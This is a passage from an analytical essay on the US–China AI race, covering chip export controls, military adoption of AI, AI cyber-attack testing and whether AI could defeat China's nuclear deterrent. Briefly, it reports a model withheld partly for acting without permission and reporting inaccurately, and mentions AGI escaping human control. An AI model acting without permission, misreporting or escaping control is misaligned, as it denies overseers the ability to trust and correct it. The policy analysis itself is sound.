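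A shortage of chips slows Chinese companies in three ways. They can run fewer experiments, so they find fewer improvements. They have to train smaller models. And once a model is finished, they can serve fewer customers or run fewer AI agents with it. Gradient Flow, a technology newsletter, stresses the limit on experiments, because much of the improvement in models comes from repeated trials. Releasing a model's weights openly reduces the last problem, since foreign customers can then run the model on chips they already own.

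Chinese companies have partly evaded the controls by smuggling chips and renting computing time in other Asian countries. Switching to domestic chips is slower. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, but it's unclear when Huawei will mass-produce the large linked systems that run the biggest models best.

The United States has loosened its rules on selling chips to China and tightened its rules on renting them. Graylin wrote in spring 2026 that Beijing required Chinese companies to get approval before buying the H200, and that remarks by the US commerce secretary suggested none had been sold. Some of China's shortage is therefore Beijing's own choice. By late November the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese firms, which Tom's Hardware said had left surplus capacity in the region. Z.ai has reportedly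 postponed releases because it lacks chips.

The case for the controls starts with Epoch's finding that better algorithms, copying and distillation probably cannot make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, said that the gap with America may be widening. The reported delays at Zhipu are better evidence that the controls work than a general comparison of the two countries, because they followed soon after a specific restriction. But they are a single case, and American laboratories were making distillation harder at about the same time, which may also have contributed to the delays.

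Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks the controls are a serious mistake. In his 2025 Cairo Review article, *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he argues that they cost American and allied chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars, provoked Chinese limits on rare earths and blocked cooperation on AI safety. He fears that Beijing might act against Taiwan, which makes the most advanced AI chips, if it believed American companies were close to AGI. He also says the leading Chinese AI companies are civilian, with little or no link to the military. Graylin, who has written with him, concedes that the Chinese state can direct these companies when it sees critical interests at stake.

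Graylin argues that the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the controls grew stricter, and that denial gives China a reason to build its own chip industry. The gap did shrink, although the government tests suggest it is still longer than two or three months. But this does not show that the controls failed, because without them the gap might have shrunk further or disappeared. His point about domestic chips is stronger, because controls may slow China for several years but leave Washington with less influence later. Epoch likewise considers a narrower gap unlikely within two or three years but is much less certain after that. Whether the delay is worth the later loss of influence depends on when the important advances come, so someone who expects AGI by 2028 should value the delay more than someone who expects it in 2050. Graylin wants narrower controls aimed at military and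 mass-casualty threats, but he accepts that some controls could still gain time in a direct conflict.

### Two powers and five races

Colin Kahl, a scholar and former Pentagon official, expects neither country to win outright. In his Foreign Affairs article *The Myth of the AI Race*, he forecasts an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". American companies would keep the lead in the most advanced AI services, while Chinese companies would spread slightly weaker but cheaper models around the world and put AI into machines, factories and infrastructure. He thinks selling China high-end American chips makes this division more likely.

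Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* divides the competition into five races. The first four are to innovate, to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence services, to bring it into the economy while managing the disruption, and to supply it to the rest of the world. The fifth is a race to the bottom, in which haste leads both countries to neglect safety. A country can be ahead in one race and behind in another, so the lead of four to nine months measured above applies only to the race to innovate.

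China looks strongest in supplying AI to the rest of the world. In July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of AI systems, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Most business tasks do not need the best model. But Epoch warns that OpenRouter's figures are misleading because most Claude users, for example, do not go through it. American companies also earn far more per user from their best models, so token counts exaggerate China's share of the market by value.

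Kahl's forecast fits the record since 2023 well, because the gap has moved within a range without closing. The forecast depends on China being able to keep copying at about the present speed. According to Epoch, China could lose that ability even if its share of the world's chips stayed the same, because American companies could use their extra compute to run more of the best AI systems on their own research and keep the results to themselves.

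## Turning AI capability into military power

The fifth step of the strong claim is that a lead in AI gives a country power over its rival, most directly through its armed forces. China's nuclear weapons are a separate obstacle. Even an advantage in conventional war requires the leading country to turn a capable model into fighting forces before its rival catches up.

### The case for a decisive effect

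Aschenbrenner's main example in Situational Awareness is the Gulf War of 1991. By his account, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It suffered 292 deaths and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq suffered 20,000 to 50,000 deaths and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He credits the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, stealth and sensors.

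He expects superintelligence to create a lead of that size very quickly. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would work on weapons day and night and fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual speed, a country two or three years ahead in superintelligence would be 20 to 30 years ahead in weapons. But Chinese models are only about four to nine months behind American ones, which at that speed would give the United States a lead of roughly three to seven and a half years in weapons technology. For a seven-month lead to become a 20-year one, military technology would have to advance at about 34 times the usual speed.

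Better technology was also only part of why the coalition won the Gulf War. The coalition had better-trained crews, fought in open desert and bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war. It had also spent years building its weapons and learning to use them. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or "the many frictions that could slow things down", but he thinks a billion superintelligent scientists would overcome enough of those frictions.

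A sudden breakthrough in one area could avoid many of these frictions. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, described this possibility to a US Senate subcommittee as the "wonder weapon" problem, a term from a RAND paper he wrote with Joel Predd. He asked the senators to imagine a laboratory announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. It might find and exploit weaknesses in an enemy's networks well enough to deliver a "splendid first cyber strike" that left the enemy unable to strike back in cyberspace.

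Mitre presents this as a possibility that deserves planning. He also told the senators that, judging by the history of military innovation, adopting a technology matters more than inventing it first. His second problem is therefore a slower change, in which armed forces adopt AGI at scale and it shifts the balance between hiding and finding, precision and numbers, and central and local command. The state that manages this change best would gain influence, even if it did not build AGI first.

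Writers disagree about how quickly AGI would affect war, mostly because they disagree about how long armed forces would take to integrate it. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US Marine Corps University, expects AI to exceed human abilities within a decade and to cause an "immediate and total disruption" of war. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* accepts that AGI could cause strategic surprise, but only if armed forces have integrated its applications into their capabilities.

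### Between a model and a usable force

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, but still concludes that building it "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". Using AGI for a particular task may cost too much, and Stokes thinks the conversion might sometimes be unworkable. For example, an AI-designed interceptor that costs ten times as much as the drone it destroys does not help much against an enemy that can keep building drones. Yet Stokes also advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, which makes sense only if he expects AGI to matter a great deal.

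Military AI needs data from a force's own sensors, supply records and maintenance logs, and it has to work with equipment that may be decades old. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) that decades of separate databases and slow bureaucracy have held back AI in the US government. They expect modernisation to take billions of dollars of procurement, especially at the Pentagon. They also cite industry surveys in which 88% of AI pilot projects never reached production. That figure comes from business and predates the AI agents of 2026. The failure rate may now be lower, but an army's systems are probably harder to connect than a retailer's.

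Slow procurement can cancel out a lead of several months in AI development. Suppose China gets a model seven months after the United States has an equally good one. If the Pentagon takes 12 months to approve and install its model, and the Chinese armed forces take four, China's will be in service a month earlier.

Weapons take longer than software because somebody has to test and build them. Suppose a new missile takes ten years, four for design and six for testing, production and training. If AI makes the design work ten times faster and changes nothing else, the missile still takes 6.4 years. Aschenbrenner argues that robots would automate production too, and that the leading country could then make millions of interceptors and billions of drones. This is possible in principle, but it depends on AI doing physical work, where it is furthest from replacing people. The first robot factories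 would also take time to build, and China already installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots.

A force also needs a doctrine, an agreed way of fighting with its new equipment, and its soldiers have to practise it and learn when to trust the AI. Horowitz and Kahn want officials to be taught about automation bias, the tendency to overestimate how accurate a system is. Trusting the AI too little is also a mistake, because a commander who checks every recommendation loses most of the speed that AI offers. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it sometimes acted without permission, and an army would have even more reason to hold back such a model. One of Mitre's five problems is an AGI that escapes human control altogether.

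The cost in the essay's title is that the United States could keep building the best models and still fall behind countries that use AI better. Horowitz and Kahn wrote in September 2025 that the leading models still reasoned shallowly, a claim that is hard to maintain after the mathematical results of 2026. Their case for adoption does not depend on that claim, but they show less clearly that pursuing AGI takes anything away from adoption. Private companies pay for most frontier research, and Horowitz and Kahn say that investment in research and electricity helps with both. The two aims probably compete mainly for officials' attention.

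### Who adopts an innovation

Some armed forces get through these stages much faster than others. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) attributes the differences to how expensive an innovation is and how difficult it is for the organisation to adopt. The expense depends on the price of the hardware and on whether the technology is available commercially or only through military research. The organisational difficulty depends on how much the innovation changes what a force regards as its main task, and on whether it threatens the status of an elite group, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

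Horowitz uses the aircraft carrier to show how hard it can be for a military to reorganise around a new technology. The Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918, but it was the world's best at battleship warfare and at first saw carriers as a way to supply spotter planes for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields, which transformed naval warfare. Horowitz thinks the United States could repeat Britain's mistake with AI if it takes its military superiority for granted.

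He described two ways AI might spread among armed forces. If military AI stays close to commercial AI, it should spread quickly, and the first adopter's advantage should be short-lived. If the most useful applications come from secret military research, or if computing costs exclude all but the richest states, the leaders should keep their advantage longer. Evidence now supports both. Any army with enough chips can run a Chinese open-weight model that is a few months behind the frontier, but very few countries can afford to train one.

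Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task. AGI might make the organisational changes easier, because it could do the work of specialists an army cannot recruit. It would not necessarily make pilots more willing to accept a smaller role.

### Electricity and submarines

In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) doubt that a general-purpose technology evens out the differences between armed forces just because civilians lead its development. They studied how electricity changed warfare up to the First World War and compared it with the submarine, which navies adopted in the same period but which had few other uses.

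| | Electricity | Submarines |
|---|---|---|
| Military uses | Lighting, communications, transport, control of guns | Mainly attacking ships |
| Effect on industry | Mass production, including of weapons | Very little |
| Time from early model to wide military use | Nearly 50 years, from the dynamo of 1866 | About 13 years, from 1900 |
| Russia compared with Britain in the First World War | Far behind | Much closer |

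Electricity mattered more militarily for searchlights, telephones, radio and aiming naval guns than for the wonder weapons people had expected. In 1911 an American magazine predicted that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores without warning and make guns obsolete. Resistance within the armed forces delayed some of the practical uses. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899, but took another 15 years to integrate it fully because senior officers thought it would reduce their authority aboard ship.

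Ding and Dafoe argue that armed forces gain most from such a technology when they can draw on a strong civilian industry. In 1904, Russia became the first country to jam an enemy's radio in battle, but it had no leading electrical companies and too few engineers. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans learned the Russians' marching orders from poorly protected messages and took 100,000 prisoners. Russia did better with submarines. In the Baltic, its best class sank eight merchant ships in 1916 and 1917, while British submarines sank 15 during the war.

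The comparison is a clever way to separate Russia's electrical weakness from its general backwardness, but it is rough. It covers one pair of countries, and Britain had only a handful of submarines in the Baltic, so the sinkings are weak evidence about the two navies as a whole.

Ding and Dafoe calculate that AI's main military effects could take until around the 2050s if AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the machine learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s. They expect these effects to come less from weapons than from communications, intelligence, logistics and decision support. As in Ding's economic theory, they consider a large supply of ordinary engineers more important than a few exceptional ones. The United States and China both have large AI industries, so the theory implies more clearly that both will pull ahead of other countries than that either will pull ahead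 of the other.

They admit that AI, unlike electricity, can act autonomously. Their own comparison also suggests a quicker route, because a single AI-designed weapon would be more like the submarine, which needed 13 years, than like electricity. Superintelligence could shorten that time, but it would have to do so drastically for a lead of less than a year to decide a war.

### Drones and AI targeting in recent wars

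Horowitz points out that the effect of a weapon depends on who has it. The machine gun helped attackers when only one side had it. When both sides had machine guns and barbed wire, the gun helped produce the stalemate of the First World War.

Recent wars with drones fit this pattern. In 2020, Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy much of Armenia's armour and air defence, and won the war over Nagorno-Karabakh in six weeks. Armenia had few drones and little protection against them. In Ukraine, both sides had huge numbers of drones by 2025, including some that used image recognition to stay on target after jamming cut the link to the pilot. Each side adapted to the other's methods, and the front line moved slowly, with heavy losses. Drones made it much more dangerous for either army to mass troops for an attack.

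AI has also helped militaries choose targets, but it has not brought a quick victory. The US military's Project Maven began by using image recognition to sort through drone video. In Gaza, the Israeli military used AI to propose bombing targets much faster than human analysts could. Hamas had nothing comparable, but the war lasted two years, and Hamas still controlled part of the territory when the ceasefire began in October 2025.

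None of these wars is a direct test of Aschenbrenner's claim. The drones relied mostly on human pilots and cheap parts, and Azerbaijan was richer than Armenia as well as better equipped. The war in Nagorno-Karabakh is some evidence that a technological lead can quickly win a conventional war against an unprepared opponent. But China's armed forces have prepared for American technology for decades and have drones of their own, so the war in Ukraine is probably the better guide.

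### Cyber attack as the nearest test

If AI can quickly become military power anywhere, it should do so in cyber operations, because an attack requires no factory and a model that can break into networks by itself is already close to being a weapon.

UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks by having them attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. One range simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Earlier models had never averaged more than 16 steps, according to CyberScoop, and Mythos Preview got further. It failed on a second range, which simulates an industrial cooling tower, because it got stuck in the office network before it reached the machinery. UK AISI reported that by May a newer version was the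 first model to complete both ranges.

AI's cyber capability has also been improving faster. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could do was doubling about every eight months. Just before Mythos Preview, it was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, but they did too well for the tests to measure them precisely. If the 4.7-month pace continues, China's lag of four to seven months in cyber capability means that the best American models can do tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best Chinese models can. That is a useful advantage, but much smaller than the one the coalition had over Iraq.

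The ranges are also easier than real targets. They have no staff or software to stop an attack, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. It judged the model "at least capable" of taking over small, weakly defended company networks by itself. A military command network should be much harder to enter, and armed forces keep some of their systems off the internet.

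Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview to large technology, security and financial companies, the Linux Foundation and 40 organisations that maintain critical software. Fixing those weaknesses helps China as well as America, because both use much of the same software. But a patch protects only the machines that have installed it, and GLM-5.3 built its Firefox attacks from patches that users had not yet received. Industrial equipment and old military systems can go unpatched for years.

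Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* examines the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber tests and that no catastrophe followed its release. This is good evidence against the most alarming predictions about criminals, but weaker evidence about governments, because a state that had found a way into a rival's networks would have strong reason to keep it secret until a war.

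Access to a network is usually temporary. When an attacker uses a weakness, the defender learns of it and can disconnect machines, restore copies or switch to another system. Just before its invasion in February 2022, Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine, including some that the Ukrainian military used. This caused real disruption, but Ukrainian forces found other ways to communicate, and Russia's army could not exploit the disruption enough to take Kyiv. A cyber attack that lasts hours or days still needs other forces ready to exploit it, and equipping and training those forces takes time.

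Mitre's splendid first strike would have to achieve far more than that, because it must leave the enemy unable to respond. If it had to disable 50 separate systems, and each attack had an independent 95% chance of success, all 50 would succeed only about 8% of the time. Even with a 99% chance for each attack, all 50 would succeed only about 60% of the time. The attacker's odds improve greatly if the systems share software, since one weakness may then open all of them. A prepared state can reduce that danger by keeping different kinds of backup, including radios and procedures that need no computers, and the attacker cannot be sure that it has found them all.

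## Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

China could fall far behind in AI, lose a conventional war and still be able to destroy American cities. As long as it can, the United States cannot safely invade China, overthrow its government or dictate terms on anything its leaders consider vital, however rich or well armed AI makes America. To dominate China, the United States would therefore also have to eliminate China's second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack.

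James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AI is very unlikely to defeat a nuclear deterrent. He uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he says nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them on an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has not persuaded North Korea to give up its own.

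Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. Deterrence therefore protects a country's vital interests much better than its minor ones, and Fearon accepts that better military AI could help a state take or hold marginal territory. An American lead in military AI could matter a lot in disputes that Beijing does not consider vital, though Taiwan is probably not one of them.

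Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, reached a similar conclusion on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They describe three ways AI might defeat a second strike. An attacker could find and destroy every launcher, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or build missile defences that stop whatever survives. Fearon expects all three to fail because too many things have to go right at once, nobody can test the plan in real conditions, and the defender has cheap countermeasures.

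### What China could retaliate with

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the American stockpile at about 3,700. The breakdown below comes from the table *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (Kristensen and colleagues, 2026).

| Chinese force | Launchers | Warheads | Main protection |
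|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles in silos | 343, many still empty | 221 | Concrete, and the number of targets |
| Intercontinental missiles on trucks | 132 | 188 | Movement and tunnels |
| Submarines | 6, with 12 missiles each | 72 | The sea |
| Regional missiles on trucks | 300, most without a nuclear role | 100 | Movement and tunnels |
| Bombers | 20 | 20 | Dispersal |
| Warheads for weapons not yet in service | | 19 | Storage |

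China's regional missiles cannot reach the American mainland, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese Nuclear Weapons, 2025* (2025) reported that its submarines could not strike it from the waters where they operate. China's deterrent against the United States therefore depends mainly on missiles in silos and on trucks. Submarines are the best reason to expect the American and British deterrents to survive, but they add much less protection to China's.

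China also stores nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles. Kristensen and colleagues estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that about 34 may be mounted. They expect any attack to follow a period of tension, which would give China time to mount the rest. They also argue that even a large nuclear power could not destroy every launcher hidden in tunnels across vast mountain areas. The expectation of warning is the weaker part of this argument, because a country that thought its AI had given it a brief advantage would have good reason to attack without any visible crisis.

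China appears to be reducing this weakness. The Pentagon believes China is moving towards an "early warning counterstrike", launching its missiles before incoming ones arrive. China probably had five early-warning satellites by early 2025. In a 2021 exercise, officers told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation. The report did not specify whether the battalion had nuclear weapons.

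An attacker that has to destroy every Chinese nuclear weapon in a first strike needs to know how many there are, and US estimates have erred in both directions. In 1999 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China would have over 460 weapons by 2020, but the Pentagon's count that year was in the low 200s. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, thinks the Pentagon has a poor record of judging the arsenal's growth, and quotes the head of US Strategic Command saying in 2025 that China had outpaced every estimate. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It also says China has loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields, but Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread loading in commercial satellite images.

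### Finding and destroying the launchers

Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and the ocean is noisy. Winter-Levy says AI might help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes. But the defender can jam the sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its submarines close to home, where it can protect them. Fearon passes on a suggestion that countries worried about their submarines being found at sea could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Qinghai.

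Missile trucks are a better target for AI. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China displays its launchers in parades, which provides pictures for training a system to recognise them. The attacker does not need an exact position, because it can bombard an area with nuclear weapons. If a truck drives at 60 kilometres an hour and the attacking missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the truck could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If analysts took another half an hour to process the image, the area would be four times as large, so faster processing would save the attacker many warheads.

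The defender's countermeasures are often simple. A mobile launcher that drives at 90 kilometres an hour instead of 60 more than doubles the area where it could be. China could also cover roads with netting, build decoy trucks or move launchers under cloud cover. The RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further, arguing that AI could help with hiding forces more than with finding them. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his idea of AI as a "fog of war machine" with the view that superintelligence would make disarming strikes possible.

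Silos cannot move, so they depend on hardening and numbers. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have long argued that technology is eroding both hardening and concealment, even without superintelligence. Both protect against counterforce, which *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (Lieber and Press, 2016) defines as strikes that aim to disarm an adversary by destroying its nuclear weapons. Greater accuracy makes hardening less effective, because a warhead that lands half as far from a silo needs only an eighth of the explosive power to do the same damage. Better remote sensing makes concealment harder. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) concludes that deterrence is "neither automatic nor permanent".

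They are right that survivability depends on continual effort, but their warnings have a long history. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* notes that two leading scholars announced the end of mutual assured destruction in 2006 and repeated the warning 17 years later. In between, China began building about 350 new silos. An attacker that assigned two warheads to each silo would use 700, nearly a fifth of the American stockpile, and many could hit silos that were empty or had already fired. Lieber and Press would expect China to take the danger seriously, and its decision to build the silos suggests that it did. The decision also shows a state with less advanced technology making a first strike much harder, as Fearon would expect.

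### The odds of destroying every launcher

If an attack has the same independent chance *p* of destroying each of *n* launchers, then:

**chance that no launcher survives = *p*^*n***

An attack with a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers has about a 37% chance of destroying them all, so at least one would survive about 63% of the time. The table also shows results for 132 launchers, the number of China's intercontinental missile trucks, and for 300, roughly the number of its intercontinental launchers that may have missiles.

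| Launchers | 95% chance for each | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 132 | 0.1% | 27% | 88% | 99% |
| 300 | Almost zero | 5% | 74% | 97% |

In reality, the launchers' fates would not be independent. Suppose the attacker has found a fault in China's command system and has an even chance of using it to stop every launch. If the attempt fails, the attacker still has the 37% chance of destroying all 100 launchers, so the overall chance of no retaliation is 68%. If the attempt is 90% likely to work, the overall chance is 94%.

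Correlation also changes the odds, even when the average success rate stays at 99%. If the 100 launchers either all survive or are all destroyed, there is a 1% chance that all survive and a 99% chance that none does. One launcher still survives on average, but the attacker now faces an unlikely enormous retaliation instead of a probable small one.

Shared faults can ruin the attacker's plan as well. If there is a one in ten chance that Chinese decoys have fooled the attacker's sensors and left some real launchers off the target list, the attacker can be at most 90% sure of success, however accurate its missiles. AI could make each strike more reliable without removing that doubt.

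### Disabling the command system

An attack on command networks is attractive because it could stop every launcher at once. The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack both the most plausible way for AI to threaten such systems and the hardest to assess. AI's recent progress in breaking into networks makes the worry reasonable. But he expects a cyberattack mainly to delay the defender's response, which would give the attacker time to destroy the launchers.

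A state can prepare for an attack on its leaders or its communications. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may contain the prime minister's instructions to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if an attack killed the leadership. Fearon recommends isolating nuclear networks much more strictly from outside connections and protecting radio orders with codes printed on paper.

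China may be more exposed because its nuclear command is centralised. In an April 2026 report that Kristensen and colleagues quote, Beijing described the command as "highly centralized", with orders coming from the Central Military Commission. Centralisation reduces the risk of an unauthorised launch, but an attacker would need to cut off fewer people and links. AI inside command systems could create another shared weakness, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports growing uncertainty about how far states are integrating it.

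History gives some support to the worry about a hidden breach. Germany trusted its Enigma cipher machines throughout the Second World War while Britain read many of the messages. But British codebreakers knew their method worked because they could read the results, whereas someone who plans to disable a nuclear command system cannot test the method on the real network without risking discovery. A failed attempt could also start a nuclear war. Chinese officials have said privately that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks its nuclear forces with conventional weapons, and the Pentagon thinks a non-nuclear attack on China's nuclear command could provoke the same response.

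### Intercepting the missiles

Missile defence has to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound and hit them within about half an hour. AI could speed up the tracking and perhaps help to design lighter interceptors. AI would also have to distinguish warheads from decoys, which are cheaper to build than interceptors. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, notes that current systems that hit missiles midway through their flight cannot do this, so they waste interceptors on decoys. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

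A defender can also deliver nuclear weapons in ways that even a perfect missile defence would not stop. In 2021 China tested a weapon that entered a partial orbit, released a manoeuvring glider and travelled about 40,000 kilometres. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Fearon adds that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities in advance, as traffickers do with drugs.

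Fearon treats a disarming strike and a near-perfect defence as alternatives, but an attacker could combine an imperfect version of each. Suppose each of the 100 launchers carries one warhead, the first strike has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, and the defences stop nine out of ten of the surviving warheads. The defences then raise the chance that no warhead gets through from 37% to about 90%. A defence that couldn't stop China's whole arsenal could still be valuable against the warheads that survive a first strike. This calculation again assumes independence and leaves out decoys and smuggled weapons, but combining the two methods weakens Fearon's case more than either does alone.

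### How sure an attacker would have to be

Fearon's best argument is that nobody could know a first-strike plan would work. Engineers can learn from an airline system's failures because it handles millions of flights, but a first strike would happen only once, with thousands of steps that nobody has performed together. Even a more intelligent planner would have to rely on simulations, which depend on what their designers know about the enemy and cannot be checked against real attacks.

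This overstates the difficulty a little, because an attacker can rehearse the search. According to Winter-Levy, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the Cold War. A country could also spend months checking how often several kinds of sensor agree about Chinese launchers. But this would not reveal launchers that all the sensors had missed, and the country could not rehearse destroying all the launchers at once.

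Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe the system and then launch hundreds or thousands of warheads. A system that picked the targets for a nuclear war would need a far better record of accurate reporting than GPT-6.1 Astra had. Winter-Levy points out that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders doubted that the public would tolerate an attack.

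Experts disagree about how successful a strike must be to be useful. Most academics who study deterrence think a partly successful strike is useless, because even a tenth of China's arsenal would devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, think losing two cities is very different from losing 20. In the example with 100 single-warhead launchers and a 99% success rate, the chance that three or more survive is about 8%. A government willing to lose two cities would consider that a good plan, but few governments would accept that loss outside a war they already expected to turn nuclear. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defence institute NIDS, describes a more optimistic school, which holds that even a vulnerable arsenal deters well because a small chance of retaliation is frightening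 enough.

### Speed, and methods nobody has imagined

Countermeasures work only if the defender has time to adopt them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore consider a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, the most serious challenge to their view. Such a takeoff would threaten the deterrent only if it produced military advantages faster than the threatened state could respond. China would see an ocean full of new sensors or a vast missile shield under construction, but it might not notice that American computers had become much better at interpreting images and signals the United States already collected.

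AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent by a slower route, through industry. It suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware tenfold, so that the leader could build what a first strike requires faster than its rival could build countermeasures. A longer version, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* by pimpale, estimates that this buildup would take two to five years once a country had a large enough lead. It adds that very accurate missiles with small warheads might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which could make leaders more willing to attack.

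This is the most concrete version of the threat, but it fits the present rivalry badly. America leads in AI by only months, and China has more industrial robots, so the American lead would have to grow a great deal and then last for years. China would probably notice the build-up, and it could add decoys and tunnels faster than America could build a missile shield. The scenario becomes more plausible if an intelligence explosion comes first.

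Superintelligence might still find a method no one has thought of. Fearon calls such arguments "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game in which the players invent the rules as they go. In these arguments, if China isolates its networks, the AI brainwashes the officers who run them, and if China smuggles bombs, the AI finds every one. If people can assume that AI has any power physics allows, he says, there is no way to discuss policy. He adds that such powers would be a reason to stop everyone from building the technology, since nobody could trust even their own government with it.

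Winter-Levy does name some limits on what AI can do. It cannot break the laws of physics. If a general chooses a route by tossing a coin in a private room, AI cannot predict the choice, because it lacks the information. It also cannot forecast events that depend on countless small interactions, and it still needs people or machines to build and operate whatever it designs. Geist makes a stronger claim, which Winter-Levy is unwilling to make, that some of the problems in combining sensor data for a first strike are beyond any possible computer.

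Fearon's limits do not prove that deterrence would survive. A new way of detecting launchers or disabling electronics might violate none of them, and physicists in 1930 could not have listed the weapons of 1945. But even an unknown method would have to work against silos, trucks, submarines and stored warheads within minutes or hours, on the first attempt, before China noticed and fired. It would also have to convince a leader who could not see it tested and whose own cities would be at risk. A method that only makes submarines visible, or only breaks into command networks, meets few of these conditions. Anyone who gives superintelligence a high chance of defeating China's deterrent needs a reason to expect it to meet all of them before China can respond.

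## Whether China is racing toward AGI, and who says so

The strong claim is urgent because of its sixth step, that China is also trying to reach AGI first. If that is true, an American pause could give China the lead. If Beijing mainly wants to use AI in factories and offices, Washington has more time than talk of a race implies.

In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian advises anyone who asks how seriously China takes AGI to first define "AGI" and say whom they mean by "China". A company founder, a city government and the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's top decision-making bodies, may each mean something different by "AGI". Qian also describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that people joke is "all about bubbles".

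In August 2026, CNAS considered four interpretations of China's approach to AGI and concluded that it is probably "a messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities, but it is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never become one. Official plans, company statements and spending give conflicting evidence of China's aims.

### Official plans

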